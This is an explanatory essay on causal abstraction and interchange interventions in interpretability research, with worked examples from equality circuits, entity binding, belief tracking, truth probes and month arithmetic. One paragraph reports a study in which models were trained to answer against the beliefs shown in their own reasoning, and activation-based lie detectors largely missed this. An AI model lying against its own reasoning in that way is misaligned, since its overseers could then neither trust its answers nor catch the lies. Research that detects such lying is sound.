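# Where the semantic values come from in causal abstraction analyses of neural networks

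## What does an interchange intervention test?

Causal abstraction is a mathematical framework for deciding when a simple, readable procedure correctly describes the inner workings of a more complicated system. In AI research, that system is usually a neural network, a program made of many simple numerical units whose connection strengths come from training rather than from a programmer. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every number in it, but reading them does not show how the network arrives at an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the procedures inside trained networks, therefore propose a procedure, change the network's internal state in a controlled way, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network followed that procedure.

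Researchers who use these procedures usually assign meanings to the parts of the network they study. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a puzzle that psychologists use to study abstract reasoning in children and animals. The participant sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. One obvious way to solve the puzzle is to judge whether the shapes match, judge whether the faces match, and then compare the two judgements. The paper describes a small neural network that solves the puzzle, locates the judgement about the faces in two of its units, and suggests that these units together represent sameness of facial expression.

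Interventions on the network can show that the two units play the role that the judgement about the faces plays in the procedure. The network receives only numbers, and the words "facial expression" come from the researchers' assumption at the outset that some of these numbers stand for faces. Going through the experiment in detail helps show how much of the claim rests on experiment and how much on that assumption.

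### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, a set of values that each variable can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. The candidate procedure, written in this form, is the high-level model. For the puzzle it has seven variables, each with the value 0 or 1. A1 and A2 stand for the two shapes, A3 and A4 for the two faces, B1 and B2 for the intermediate judgements, and C for the answer. All three computed variables use the same rule, XNOR, which returns 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ:

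- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
- C = XNOR(B1, B2)

An interpretation assigns real-world meanings to these values. Under the intended interpretation, A3 = 1 means that the first face is smiling, B2 = 1 means that the two faces have the same expression, and C = 1 means "yes". Psychologists and interpretability researchers call the general problem the hierarchical equality task, because solving it requires judging a relation between two relations.

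Running the model means applying its mechanisms in order, starting from the inputs. The input (1,1,1,0), which represents two matching shapes and two different faces, gives B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0, so the answer is "no".

An intervention changes a mechanism. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, replaces the rule for a variable with a constant. If the experimenter sets B2 to 1 while the input stays at (1,1,1,0), B2 no longer depends on the faces, the rest of the model works as before, and C becomes 1. A causal model therefore gives the right answer for each input and also determines what happens in situations that never arise in normal running, such as two different faces being judged the same.

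An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that sets a variable to the value it takes on another input. A walk-through by the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to the result. On the base input 1, 3, 5, the high-level model has an intermediate sum of 4 and an answer of 9. On the source input 4, 5, 6, it has an intermediate sum of 9 and an answer of 15. Replacing the base's intermediate sum with the source's gives 9 + 5 = 14.

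The experimenter then does the same thing to the network. She records the state of some chosen units while the network processes the source, writes that state into the same units while it processes the base, and lets the rest of the computation run. An output of 14 is evidence that the chosen units hold the sum of the first two numbers. The prediction is quite specific, since neither input normally produces 14. The experimenter also does not have to guess which pattern of activations stands for 9, because the network produces that pattern when it processes the source.

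### A network small enough to check by hand

The puzzle-solving network from Geiger and colleagues has four inputs (x1 to x4), two rows of four hidden units (u1 to u4 and v1 to v4) and one output (y). Its only non-linear ingredient is the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. With the weights multiplied out, the units compute the following:

- u1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and u2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
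- u3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and u4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- v1 = ReLU(u1 + u2 − u3 − u4) and v2 = ReLU(u3 + u4 − u1 − u2)
- v3 = ReLU(u1 + u2) and v4 = ReLU(u3 + u4)
- y = ReLU(v1 + v2 − 0.99·v3 − 0.99·v4)

An output of zero counts as "yes" and a positive output as "no". When x1 and x2 are equal, u1 and u2 are both zero; when they differ, one is 1 and the other is zero. The units u3 and u4 respond to the second pair in the same way. If exactly one pair matches, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a "no". If both pairs match, the output is zero. If neither does, the sum inside the last ReLU is −1.98, so the output is again zero. The signs in front of 0.99 must be negative, because with plus signs two mismatched pairs would give 1.98, the wrong answer.

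To compare this network with the XNOR circuit, the analyst assigns each high-level variable a separate group of units and a rule that turns the group's activations into a value of the variable. Each input xi corresponds to Ai, which takes the same value. The group {u1, u2} corresponds to B1, which is 1 if the two activations are equal and 0 if they differ. The group {u3, u4} corresponds to B2 by the same rule. The output y corresponds to C, which is 1 if y is zero or less. The analyst leaves out the second hidden row, which corresponds to nothing in the circuit. A high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if it can be obtained by grouping units in this way and stays correct under interventions on the groups.

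Suppose the base is (1,1,1,0) and the source is (0,1,0,0). The first two values are equal in the base but not in the source. The experimenter copies u1 and u2 from the source run into the base run.

| Run | First hidden row | Second hidden row | Output | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1,1,1,0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01, "no" | B1 = 1, B2 = 0, C = 0 |
| Source (0,1,0,0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, "no" | B1 = 0, B2 = 1, C = 0 |
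| Base with u1 and u2 from the source | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, "yes" | B1 = 0, B2 = 0, C = 1 |

The output flips from "no" to "yes", as the circuit predicts. The swap carried over the mismatch in the first pair, which the network then compared with the mismatch already present in the second. It cannot have worked by carrying over the source's answer, because both unaltered runs output "no".

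The general requirement fits on one line:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level system, here the network, and H is the high-level model. The letter i stands for an intervention on the network, and L_i is the network with that intervention in force. Run gives the complete list of values that result from running the computation. The function τ (tau) translates network activations into high-level values, and ω (omega) translates interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. The line means that intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the high-level model with it.

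In the worked example, the left-hand route starts from the third row of the table. Translating the activations gives A1 to A4 = (1,1,1,0), B1 = 0 because 0 and 1 differ, B2 = 0 because 1 and 0 differ, and C = 1 because the output is zero. On the right-hand route, ω turns "set u1 and u2 to 0 and 1" into "set B1 to 0". The circuit then computes B2 = XNOR(1,0) = 0 and C = XNOR(0,0) = 1, so the two routes agree on every variable.

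They agree for all other inputs too. The later units depend only on the sum of u1 and u2, which is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched one, so any source with the same value of B1 has the same effect. The 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources give 256 swaps for B1, and the circuit predicts the network's output in all of them. The same holds for swapping B2, and for swapping B1 and B2 at once from two different sources.

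### Counting the successes

Perfect agreement is rare outside hand-built examples, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that IIA reduces to ordinary task accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input, since such a swap changes nothing. Any information IIA provides beyond task accuracy therefore comes from swaps between different inputs.

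Another circuit from the paper on computational explanation shows how much interchange interventions add. In this circuit, a variable D1 computes XNOR(A1, A2), just as B1 does. A second variable, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. Someone who only recorded D1's value alongside the inputs would find an exact correlation with "the shapes match" for the first pair, but nothing downstream uses D1. If the analyst pairs D1 with B1 and performs the 256 swaps, the output never changes. The prediction is therefore right only when base and source happen to agree about the first pair, which is half the time, so IIA is 50% even though task accuracy is 100%. The main advantage of interchange interventions over probing is that they test whether the network uses the information. Probing, an older technique, trains a separate small model to read a concept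 off a network's activations, and it can succeed on information that the network never uses.

One successful swap is weak evidence, however. Suppose the analyst working on the hand-built network had wrongly paired B1 with u1 and u3. For the base and source in the table, copying these two units turns the first hidden row into zeros and the output into "yes". This matches the prediction only by accident, because the swap removed the mismatch between the faces instead of adding one between the shapes. Across all 256 combinations, the wrong pairing gives the predicted output in 146, an IIA of about 57%. A more basic fault is that no rule could turn the activations of u1 and u3 into the value of B1. Both units are zero for the input (0,0,0,0), where B1 should be 1, and for (0,1,0,0), where B1 should be 0.

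### Why trained networks need an alignment map

In the 1980s, connectionist researchers, who studied neural networks as models of the mind, found that training tends to produce overlapping codes, in which one unit helps represent several things and each thing is spread over many units. A variable may therefore have no group of units to itself, and a search through groups of units can fail to find a structure that the network does have.

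Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs p and q. Its hidden layer rotates the point (p, q) by 20 degrees:

- h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
- h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network's answer is "true" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is positive, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose the analyst guesses that h1 holds p and h2 holds q. Take (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source. Replacing p with 1 in the high-level model changes the answer to "true". In the network, the base has h1 = −0.34 and h2 = 0.94, and the source has h1 = 0.60. Swapping in the source's h1 gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false". The prediction fails because h1 is a mixture of p and q.

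Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees before the swap fixes this, because the coordinates are then exactly p and q. Replacing the first coordinate turns (0,1) into (1,1). Rotating forward again gives hidden activations of 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is 0.08, which is "true". Both experiments use the same network weights and differ only in how the analyst describes the hidden layer.

An alignment map is an invertible function that re-describes a layer's activations so that the analyst can pair parts of the new description with high-level variables. It has to be invertible because the experimenter edits the new description and must then convert it back into activations for the rest of the network to process. A network implements a high-level model if the model is a causal abstraction of the network under some permitted alignment map. The choice of which maps to permit matters greatly.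 *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if every invertible function is allowed, then under mild assumptions a network implements any algorithm for the task it solves.

In the "and" example the right rotation is easy to see from the weights. For larger networks Geiger, Wu and their co-authors introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation. The experimenter first picks a layer and decides how many dimensions to reserve for each high-level variable. For a single variable, the altered hidden state is

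h_new = R⁻¹(K·R·h_base + S·R·h_source)

Here h_base and h_source are the layer's activations on the two inputs, and R is the rotation. S keeps the coordinates reserved for the variable and sets the others to zero, while K does the reverse. The intervention rotates both states, takes the variable's coordinates from the source and all the others from the base, and uses R⁻¹ to rotate the result back.

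The network then finishes its computation from h_new. The high-level model, under the matching intervention, supplies the output that the network should give. The difference between the two outputs is the error, which gradient descent reduces by adjusting R in many small steps. The network's weights and the high-level model stay frozen throughout, so the search changes only the description of the layer.

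The first test of DAS was the hierarchical equality task. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network to solve it, using a random vector to represent each object, and the network was also correct on objects that were not in its training data. For the high-level model with both equality judgements, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 at the first layer of a 16-unit network, using eight dimensions. A brute-force search over groups of individual neurons reached 0.60. Replacing the learned rotation with the nearest alignment to individual neurons gave 0.73. By the third layer, every method had fallen to about 0.5, which is chance for a yes-or-no output. Geiger and colleagues report the best of three runs, measured on the same data they used to fit the rotation.

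Comparison with other high-level models makes the result more convincing. A model whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object also solves the task, but its IIA stayed close to 0.5 at every layer. Splitting the subspace for the first judgement further, to test whether it merely stored the first object, also gave an IIA of about 0.5. The subspace at the first layer therefore seems to encode whether the two objects are equal, separately from which object came first.

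The fall-off in later layers depends on the choice of map. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with rotations and saw the same decline at the third layer. With more flexible, non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect at all three layers. The original finding therefore shows where a rotation can isolate the two judgements, but not whether the deeper layers still contain them in some other form.

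DAS remains a standard tool for studying language models. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses it to trace how models handle pronouns, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study how Llama does arithmetic on cyclic concepts. It can be laborious, because finding the right location may mean fitting a separate alignment at many places in the network (*PLOT*, 2026). Researchers also dispute how much a high score proves. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network, even when the maps are rotations.

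### Vehicle, value and content

When an analyst says that a network state means "these two faces show the same expression", the claim involves a vehicle, a value and a content. The vehicle is the physical or mathematical state in the network that represents something. In the hand-built network, it is the joint activation of u3 and u4. In a trained network it is more abstract, such as a region of a rotated subspace to which every unit in the layer contributes a little. The value is the setting of the high-level variable, here B2 = 1. The content is what the vehicle represents, here that the two faces show the same expression.

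An interchange intervention tests the link between vehicle and value. It can show that when u3 and u4 are equal, the rest of the network behaves as the circuit does when B2 is 1. The calculation does not involve faces. If x3 and x4 recorded whether two coins had landed heads up, the activations in the table would not change and the IIA would still be 100%, but B2 = 1 would mean that the coins had landed the same way up.

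The reference to faces comes from the task's inputs and outputs, whose meanings the analyst settles before the analysis begins. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues explicitly assume that the inputs already stand for shapes and expressions and that the output already stands for "yes" or "no", and they set aside the question of how inputs and outputs acquire such meanings. They then derive the content of the inner state from its causal role. B2 depends on the two face inputs, is 1 exactly when they are equal, and affects the answer, so it represents sameness of expression. The experiment is evidence for the causal role, and a failed swap would count against the label. But the step from "these two inputs are equal" to "these two faces show the same expression" relies on the meanings already given to the inputs.

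## What does the analyst supply, and what can the experiment overturn?

The analyst decides what the inputs and outputs mean and proposes which inner values to look for. These proposals begin as guesses, and an experiment can reject one when a rival guess predicts a different output for the same swap. A published result therefore counts as a discovery only to the extent that the researchers tested it against serious rivals on inputs where the predictions differ, and studies vary widely in how well they did this.

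### Logical relations between phrases

In natural-language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) studied networks trained on MQNLI, a difficult collection of computer-generated sentence pairs. For example, "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread" are a contradiction. Their main network was BERT, an early language model from Google, which labelled 88% of unseen pairs correctly after training.

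The proposed procedure works out how matching words in the sentences relate to each other, uses those relations to compare phrases, and then compares the whole sentences. The intermediate values are logical relations. For example, "happy baker" entails "baker", since every happy baker is a baker. The relation between "happy person" and "happy baker" is reverse entailment, since the second phrase is narrower.

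A shortened example shows what a swap should do. The base pair begins "some happy baker" and "no baker", and is labeled contradiction. The source pair begins "every happy person" and "some happy baker", and is labeled entailment. If the experimenter copies the state that supposedly holds the relation between the noun phrases from the source to the base, the base keeps its own "some" and "no", but the relation between its noun phrases becomes reverse entailment, as in "some person sings" and "no baker sings". Both sentences can be true and neither follows from the other, so the predicted label is neutral. If the copied state held the source's final label instead, the output would be entailment, and if it played no part, the output would remain contradiction.

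Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 pairs that the network labelled correctly and ran the swap for all one million ordered combinations. They then searched for the largest set of pairs within which every swap gave the predicted label. For the relation between the object noun phrases, that set contained 383 pairs (38.3%). For other relations, it contained only 5.5% to 21.4% of the pairs. They also ran the search on an LSTM, an older type of network, which labelled only 46% of unseen pairs correctly. Its largest set for the object noun phrases contained 0.7% of the pairs.

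The closest alternatives were variables computed from slightly different words. Leaving out the two adjectives shrank the set to 8.8%, which is good evidence that the network's comparison takes the adjectives into account. Adding the subject noun of the first sentence gave 37.2%, only 11 pairs fewer than the favoured account, so the experiment barely separates these two. Training may also have helped create the structure, because the researchers trained both networks to predict the relation between every pair of matching phrases. But this training did not guarantee the result, since the LSTM had it too and shows almost no trace of the structure.

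Since then, researchers have largely switched from searching through whole activation vectors to learning subspaces. Much of the work has also moved to larger language models that answer questions about short texts.

### An entity or its place in the text

To answer questions about a story, a network has to keep track of which property belongs to which person or thing. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for such records in the early language models BART and T5. Some of their texts list the contents of several beakers, then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. A linear probe on T5's activations gave the complete final contents for 75.5% of beakers, compared with 62.7% for guessing that nothing had changed.

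To check that the network uses this information, they also copied activations between two texts, one that ended by draining the first beaker and one that ended by draining the second. In the first text, they replaced the activations for the second beaker's description with those from the second text. The resulting activations matched no text the network had read, but if the copied ones recorded the beaker's current contents, the network should now treat both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction made sense with both beakers empty in 75.4% of cases, compared with 37.9% for the unaltered first text. For BART, the figures were 57.7% and 20.4%. This shows that the network uses the stored information, but not how it connects a beaker with its contents.

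*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that language models use tags, called binding IDs, to track which entities belong together. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. On this account, the network adds one tag to the activations for "Alice" and "France", and a different tag to those for "Bob" and "Thailand". When a question mentions Alice, the network retrieves the country with the matching tag.

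They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the tags on the two countries while leaving those on the names unchanged. If the model uses the tags to pair names with countries, it should now pair Alice with Thailand. In a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy on the original pairing fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for questions about the first person. Swapping the tags on the names as well should restore the original pairing, and accuracy returned to 0.97. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

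They also tested whether the network looks up a country by its location in the text. They changed the position codes so that the two names, or the two countries, swapped places. The pairing hardly changed, which counts against lookup by location. But the names and countries kept their tags when they moved, so the tag could still record which pair came first.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tested that possibility directly. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and a question asks what one of them believes a container holds. A simplified pair of inputs works like this:

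- **Base:** Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. What does Carla believe the cup contains? The answer is coffee.
- **Source:** Carla fills a cup with tea, then Bob fills a bottle with water. What does Carla believe the cup contains? The answer is tea.

The experimenter copies the network's state at the last token before the answer from the source run into the base run. One hypothesis is that this state holds the drink itself, so the network should answer "tea". The rival hypothesis is that the state holds only the drink's place in the order of mention. Tea is the first drink in the source, so the copied value would be "first drink", and the network should look up the first drink in the base story and answer "beer". If the state plays no part, the answer should stay "coffee".

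"Beer" is a very specific prediction because it is the right answer to neither question. In Llama-3-70B, a language model from Meta, copying the state at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", while copying the state after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test cases. Both hypotheses are therefore correct, but at different depths. The network first represents the drink it needs by order of mention, then retrieves the word itself between layers 52 and 56. If an analyst had labelled the state at layer 40 "tea", the swaps would have shown that the label was wrong, because copying that state produced "beer".

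Another experiment also rules out the word itself as the source of the effect. Prakash and colleagues swapped the order of a story's two sentences without changing any words, then copied states only between identical words, such as "beer" and "beer". Any change in the answer then has to come from stored information about the word's place in the story. At layers 33 to 38, the copying switched the answer to the other drink, as the order-of-mention account predicts.

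Prakash and colleagues are less certain about stories in which one character can see what the other does. In these stories, the network also retrieves information about the observed character. They suspect that this information is the character's place in the order of mention, but say they cannot determine exactly what it is from stories with only two characters.

### One pair of inputs, four predictions

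Order of mention works well as an explanation for short texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tests whether it still works for longer ones, using inputs for which three accounts predict different answers. The base text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The source text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The experimenter again copies the last token's state from the source run into the base run.

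| What the state might hold | Value in the source | Predicted answer in the base |
|---|---|---|
| The place of the pair in the list | second | jam |
| The person in the question | Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer word | pie | pie |
| Nothing relevant | none | tea |

Each prediction follows from running the corresponding high-level model with the copied value. If the state holds the position of Ann's pair, which is second in the source, the network returns jam from the second pair in the base. If it holds "Ann", the network returns ale, the item paired with Ann in the base. If it holds a pointer to "pie", the network finds that word in the base and returns it.

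Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the experiment with lists of 20 groups. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, place in the list determined the answer for groups near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the network's behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring positions or followed one of the other two accounts. They then built a high-level model that combines all three accounts and compared its predicted probabilities for the possible answers with the network's. The similarity averaged 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model using only place in the list scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating every answer as equally likely.

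These results overturned the account based on place in the list. Earlier experiments had found good evidence for that account, but mostly with two or three groups, where the network can rely on place. The new study found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

The table also doesn't distinguish a state that contains the answer from one that contains only a pointer to it, because "pie" is the answer to the source question and both states would produce it. The researchers therefore changed the source so that Ann loves cod, a word that does not appear in the base. If the state holds the answer, the network should now output "cod", but if it holds a pointer, the base has no such word for it to refer to. At the layer they had been using, the network did not output "cod". One layer later it did, which shows that the network can give an answer that is missing from the text,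 so the earlier layer must hold a pointer.

### True, probable or merely asserted

Truth is harder to isolate because true statements in ordinary text also tend to be probable, widely believed and often repeated. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two methods of training probes to tell from a network's activations whether a statement is true. The probes failed to generalise in very basic ways, including to statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that, even if language models have beliefs, such methods are unlikely to measure them.

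In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded with collections of simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, many with negated versions. They averaged a network's activations separately over the true and false statements and took the difference between the averages as a "truth direction". To test whether the network used this direction, they added it to the network's state while it read a false statement, then asked it to label the statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". An interchange intervention would instead copy the state from one particular input. A score of 0 means the addition had no effect, and 1 means the network labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. In a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85.

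The main alternative to interpreting the direction as truth was that it tracks how probable the text is. Negated statements can distinguish the two because their most probable ending can make them false. For example, the network rates "France" as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark trained a second set of probes on non-factual text with probable and improbable endings. These probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones when truth and probability conflicted, so "probable" is the wrong interpretation of the activations.

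The intervention results were less clear. Adding the direction for probable text to false statements scored 0.70, not far below the 0.85 for the truth direction. The gap was probably small because the test statements were unnegated Spanish translations, for which truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so the two hypotheses predict similar results. Repeating the intervention on negated statements would have been a better test. When the intervention went from true to false, the gap was wider, at 0.54 against 0.97.

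Marks and Tegmark say they cannot distinguish truth from common belief or verifiability, because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements. Distinguishing truth from common belief would require statements that are false but widely believed. Later studies have tried several ways to separate such properties, with mixed results.

Researchers still disagreed in 2025 about whether a single truth direction exists. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that only some language models have a consistent one, depending on how capable the model is. In those models, simple probes find it and generalise well. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third label, "neither", for statements whose truth a model has no basis to judge, and reports that common linear classifiers do not capture reliable directions for truth.

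*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) bears on whether a truth probe's direction should be read as "commonly believed". It compares false statements that people accepted in some past era with false statements that people did not accept at the time. The probe that separates the two groups has a direction nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's, so being believed at the time seems to be represented differently from being true. The paper also warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

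The most informative evidence for the interpretation "said to be true" comes from *Social Priors* (2026). The paper fitted a truth direction on Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and translations, and applied it unchanged to versions of the model trained further on texts that describe different "worlds". If the direction registers what a model has learned to accept, negating claims from the model's own world should lower the reading, and negating claims from worlds it rejects should raise it. This happened in all 12 testable cases. The facts were the same for every version of the model, but the readings changed with the training text, so "true according to what the model learned" fits better than "true".

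A model's answers may also differ from what it has learned. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to give answers that contradicted the beliefs shown in their written reasoning. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities was much less accurate on these models than on models prompted with a reason to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning was still 82% accurate, averaged over lies and honest answers, partly because the selection of models favoured beliefs that were easy to read in the reasoning.

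These newer tests mostly read activations without changing them. They show which property a direction correlates with, but give less evidence than the entity experiments about which property the network uses to choose its output.

### Months on a circle or in a sum

A language model could plausibly answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" in two ways. Earlier research had found that language models represent the months in a circle, like the numbers on a clock face. It had also found that small networks trained on modular arithmetic, where counting starts again after a fixed number, use periodic representations that suit such a circle. The natural guess was that a language model moves six steps round the circle from August to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* compares this with a less elegant procedure in Llama-3.1-8B, in which the model treats August as 8, adds 6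 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February.

Both procedures end in February, so we can't tell them apart by the answer to the original question, but their intermediate values differ. The numbers 9 and 21 both lead to September. They are the same point on the circle, because a point represents only the final month, but they remain different numbers in the addition procedure until the final conversion.

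To separate the hypotheses, the researchers used ordinary addition, where the difference would show up in the output. The source prompt is "six months after August", and the base prompt is a plain sum such as "3 + 5 =". They copied the state of a learned subspace at layer 18, just after the network combines its two inputs, from the source into the base. If that subspace holds a sum, the network should output "14". If it holds a position on the circle, it doesn't distinguish 14 from 2, and the network might output "2" or even "February".

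The network output the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, such as 114 instead of 14. This may be because the network does not represent the hundreds when it works with months, since the sums are always small. The swap never raised the probability of a month name. Sources with sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although both correspond to September.

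The reverse swap also worked. Copying the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to produce "February". The network gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months it did about as well as on unaltered questions. The swaps also help explain some of the network's mistakes. For example, it often gets "twenty months after October" wrong, where the correct total is 30. For 63% of the month questions it got wrong, copying the state into a plain sum produced the correct total, so the network had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

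Other evidence supports this conclusion. The researchers found no reliable circle of months at the final token until layers 22 to 25, well after the network had combined its inputs. They also identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one part of layer 18, that take part in addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. Nearly all the neurons they found for months, weekdays and hours are among these 28.

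The experiment can partly test even the numbering of the months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* assumes that January is 1. If the network started from 0, August would be 7, and the copied state should make it write "13" instead of "14". For weekdays, where the starting point is less obvious, the paper bases its numbering on other experiments.

The finding covers only one model and questions that count forwards, and the researchers did not study how the network turns 14 into February. It is still the clearest example here of an experiment overturning what an analyst would have expected. The circle was a reasonable guess, since the network does represent months in a circle, but the network does not use that circle to calculate the answer.

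### When training puts the structure there

In all of these studies, the researchers asked which procedure a trained network followed. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022) to train a network to follow a procedure chosen in advance. The researcher chooses a high-level model and decides which part of the network will hold each variable. During training, she performs interchange interventions, compares the network's output with the high-level model's prediction, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference.

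The calculation resembles distributed alignment search, but it keeps the description of the layer fixed and changes the network. If the error reaches zero for every swap, the network implements the chosen model. A high IIA shows that the training succeeded, and swaps on new inputs can show whether the structure generalises. It would be misleading to call the structure a discovery, since the researcher put it there. The network may implement its procedure as fully as one that learned it unaided, so the interchange test alone does not show where the structure came from.

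### What every analysis takes as given

None of these experiments tests what the inputs and outputs mean. Those meanings come from whoever wrote the task.

| Study | Inputs and outputs | What fixes their meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | Sentence pairs and three labels | A labelling program that follows rules of logic for English phrases |
| Li and colleagues | Texts about beakers and the next instruction | State descriptions supplied with the dataset |
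| Feng and Steinhardt, Prakash and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Short texts, questions and one-word answers | Templates that state who goes with what |
| Marks and Tegmark | Factual statements and the labels "TRUE" and "FALSE" | Truth labels supplied with the dataset |
| *Arithmetic in the Wild* | Questions about dates, times and sums | The calendar, the clock and ordinary arithmetic |

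In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues explicitly assume that the inputs and outputs are "already associated with semantic content". The analyst can stipulate that content for a high-level model. For a three-year-old who solves the puzzle with shapes and faces, Geiger and colleagues assume that perception has already produced inner states that stand for a black diamond or a smiling face. They call the question of how such states acquire their meaning "thorny and important".

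The assumption matters more for some labels than for others. "First drink mentioned" mainly describes the text itself. Someone who could not read English could check which of two marked words came first, and the result in Llama-3-70B would still hold. The label "tea" depends more on the assumption, because the experiment shows only that the state leads the network to write a particular word, and the connection between that word and the drink comes from English speakers.

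The label "belief" depends even more on the task. In the stories where neither character sees the other, the variables that Prakash and colleagues found record the order of characters, containers and drinks. The same variables could be used to answer a question about what the cup actually contains. The wording of the question and the story around it make the answer a report of Carla's belief.

The label "true" depends on facts outside the network more than any other label does. Whether a statement is true depends on what its words mean and how things are, and the network's activations determine neither. An experimenter can test whether a state responds to negation, or whether it follows probability or the training text. She can reject the label "probable" if the state doesn't follow probability when a statement is true but improbable, or probable but false. But she can identify those cases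 only because she already knows what the statements mean and which of them are true.

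## Can the test tell two interpretations of the same model apart?

Swapping network states can rule out one label for a state in favor of another only if the two labels lead to different predicted outputs. The predicted outputs, and therefore the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), stay the same when an analyst renames the values of an inner variable, gives the inputs and outputs new meanings, or chooses a different property that coincides with the first on every input she tests. Renaming is harmless, but the other two changes leave doubt about what a state represents.

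### Renaming the values

In the equality circuit, B1 and B2 are 1 for a matching pair and 0 for a mismatched one. Using 1 for a match is only a convention. An analyst who prefers the opposite convention can write the circuit with XOR, which returns 1 when its two inputs differ:

- B1′ = XOR(A1, A2)
- B2′ = XOR(A3, A4)
- C = XNOR(B1′, B2′)

The rule for C stays the same, because two values are equal exactly when their opposites are equal. (If she renamed only B1, she would have to change the rule for C to XOR.) With the earlier base (1,1,1,0) and source (0,1,0,0), the swap in the original circuit puts B1 = 0 into a base where B2 = 0, so C is 1. In the renamed circuit, it puts B1′ = 1 into a base where B2′ = 1, so C is also 1. The two circuits agree on all the other swaps too.

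The same trick works for any inner variable. Suppose a model computes B = f(parents) and then C = g(B, others). Let σ (sigma) be a permutation of B's values, which means a rule that exchanges their names without merging any two of them. The renamed model is

B′ = σ(f(parents)) and C = g(σ⁻¹(B′), others)

If B has the value b on the source, an interchange intervention sets B′ to σ(b). The mechanism for C turns σ(b) back into b before using it, so the output matches the original model's for every base and source. A variable with k values has k! possible namings, and all of them have the same IIA. A yes-or-no variable has two namings, and a variable for the twelve months has 479,001,600.

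In distributed alignment search, the experimenter copies coordinates from the source to the base without having to say which region of the subspace stands for 1. As Sutter and colleagues point out, the method mostly ignores how activations translate into inner values and relies on the fixed translation of the network's last layer into an answer. In *Causal Abstraction*, whatever state the network reaches on an input gets the inner value that the high-level model has on that input. Geiger and colleagues say they assign these values "by stipulation".

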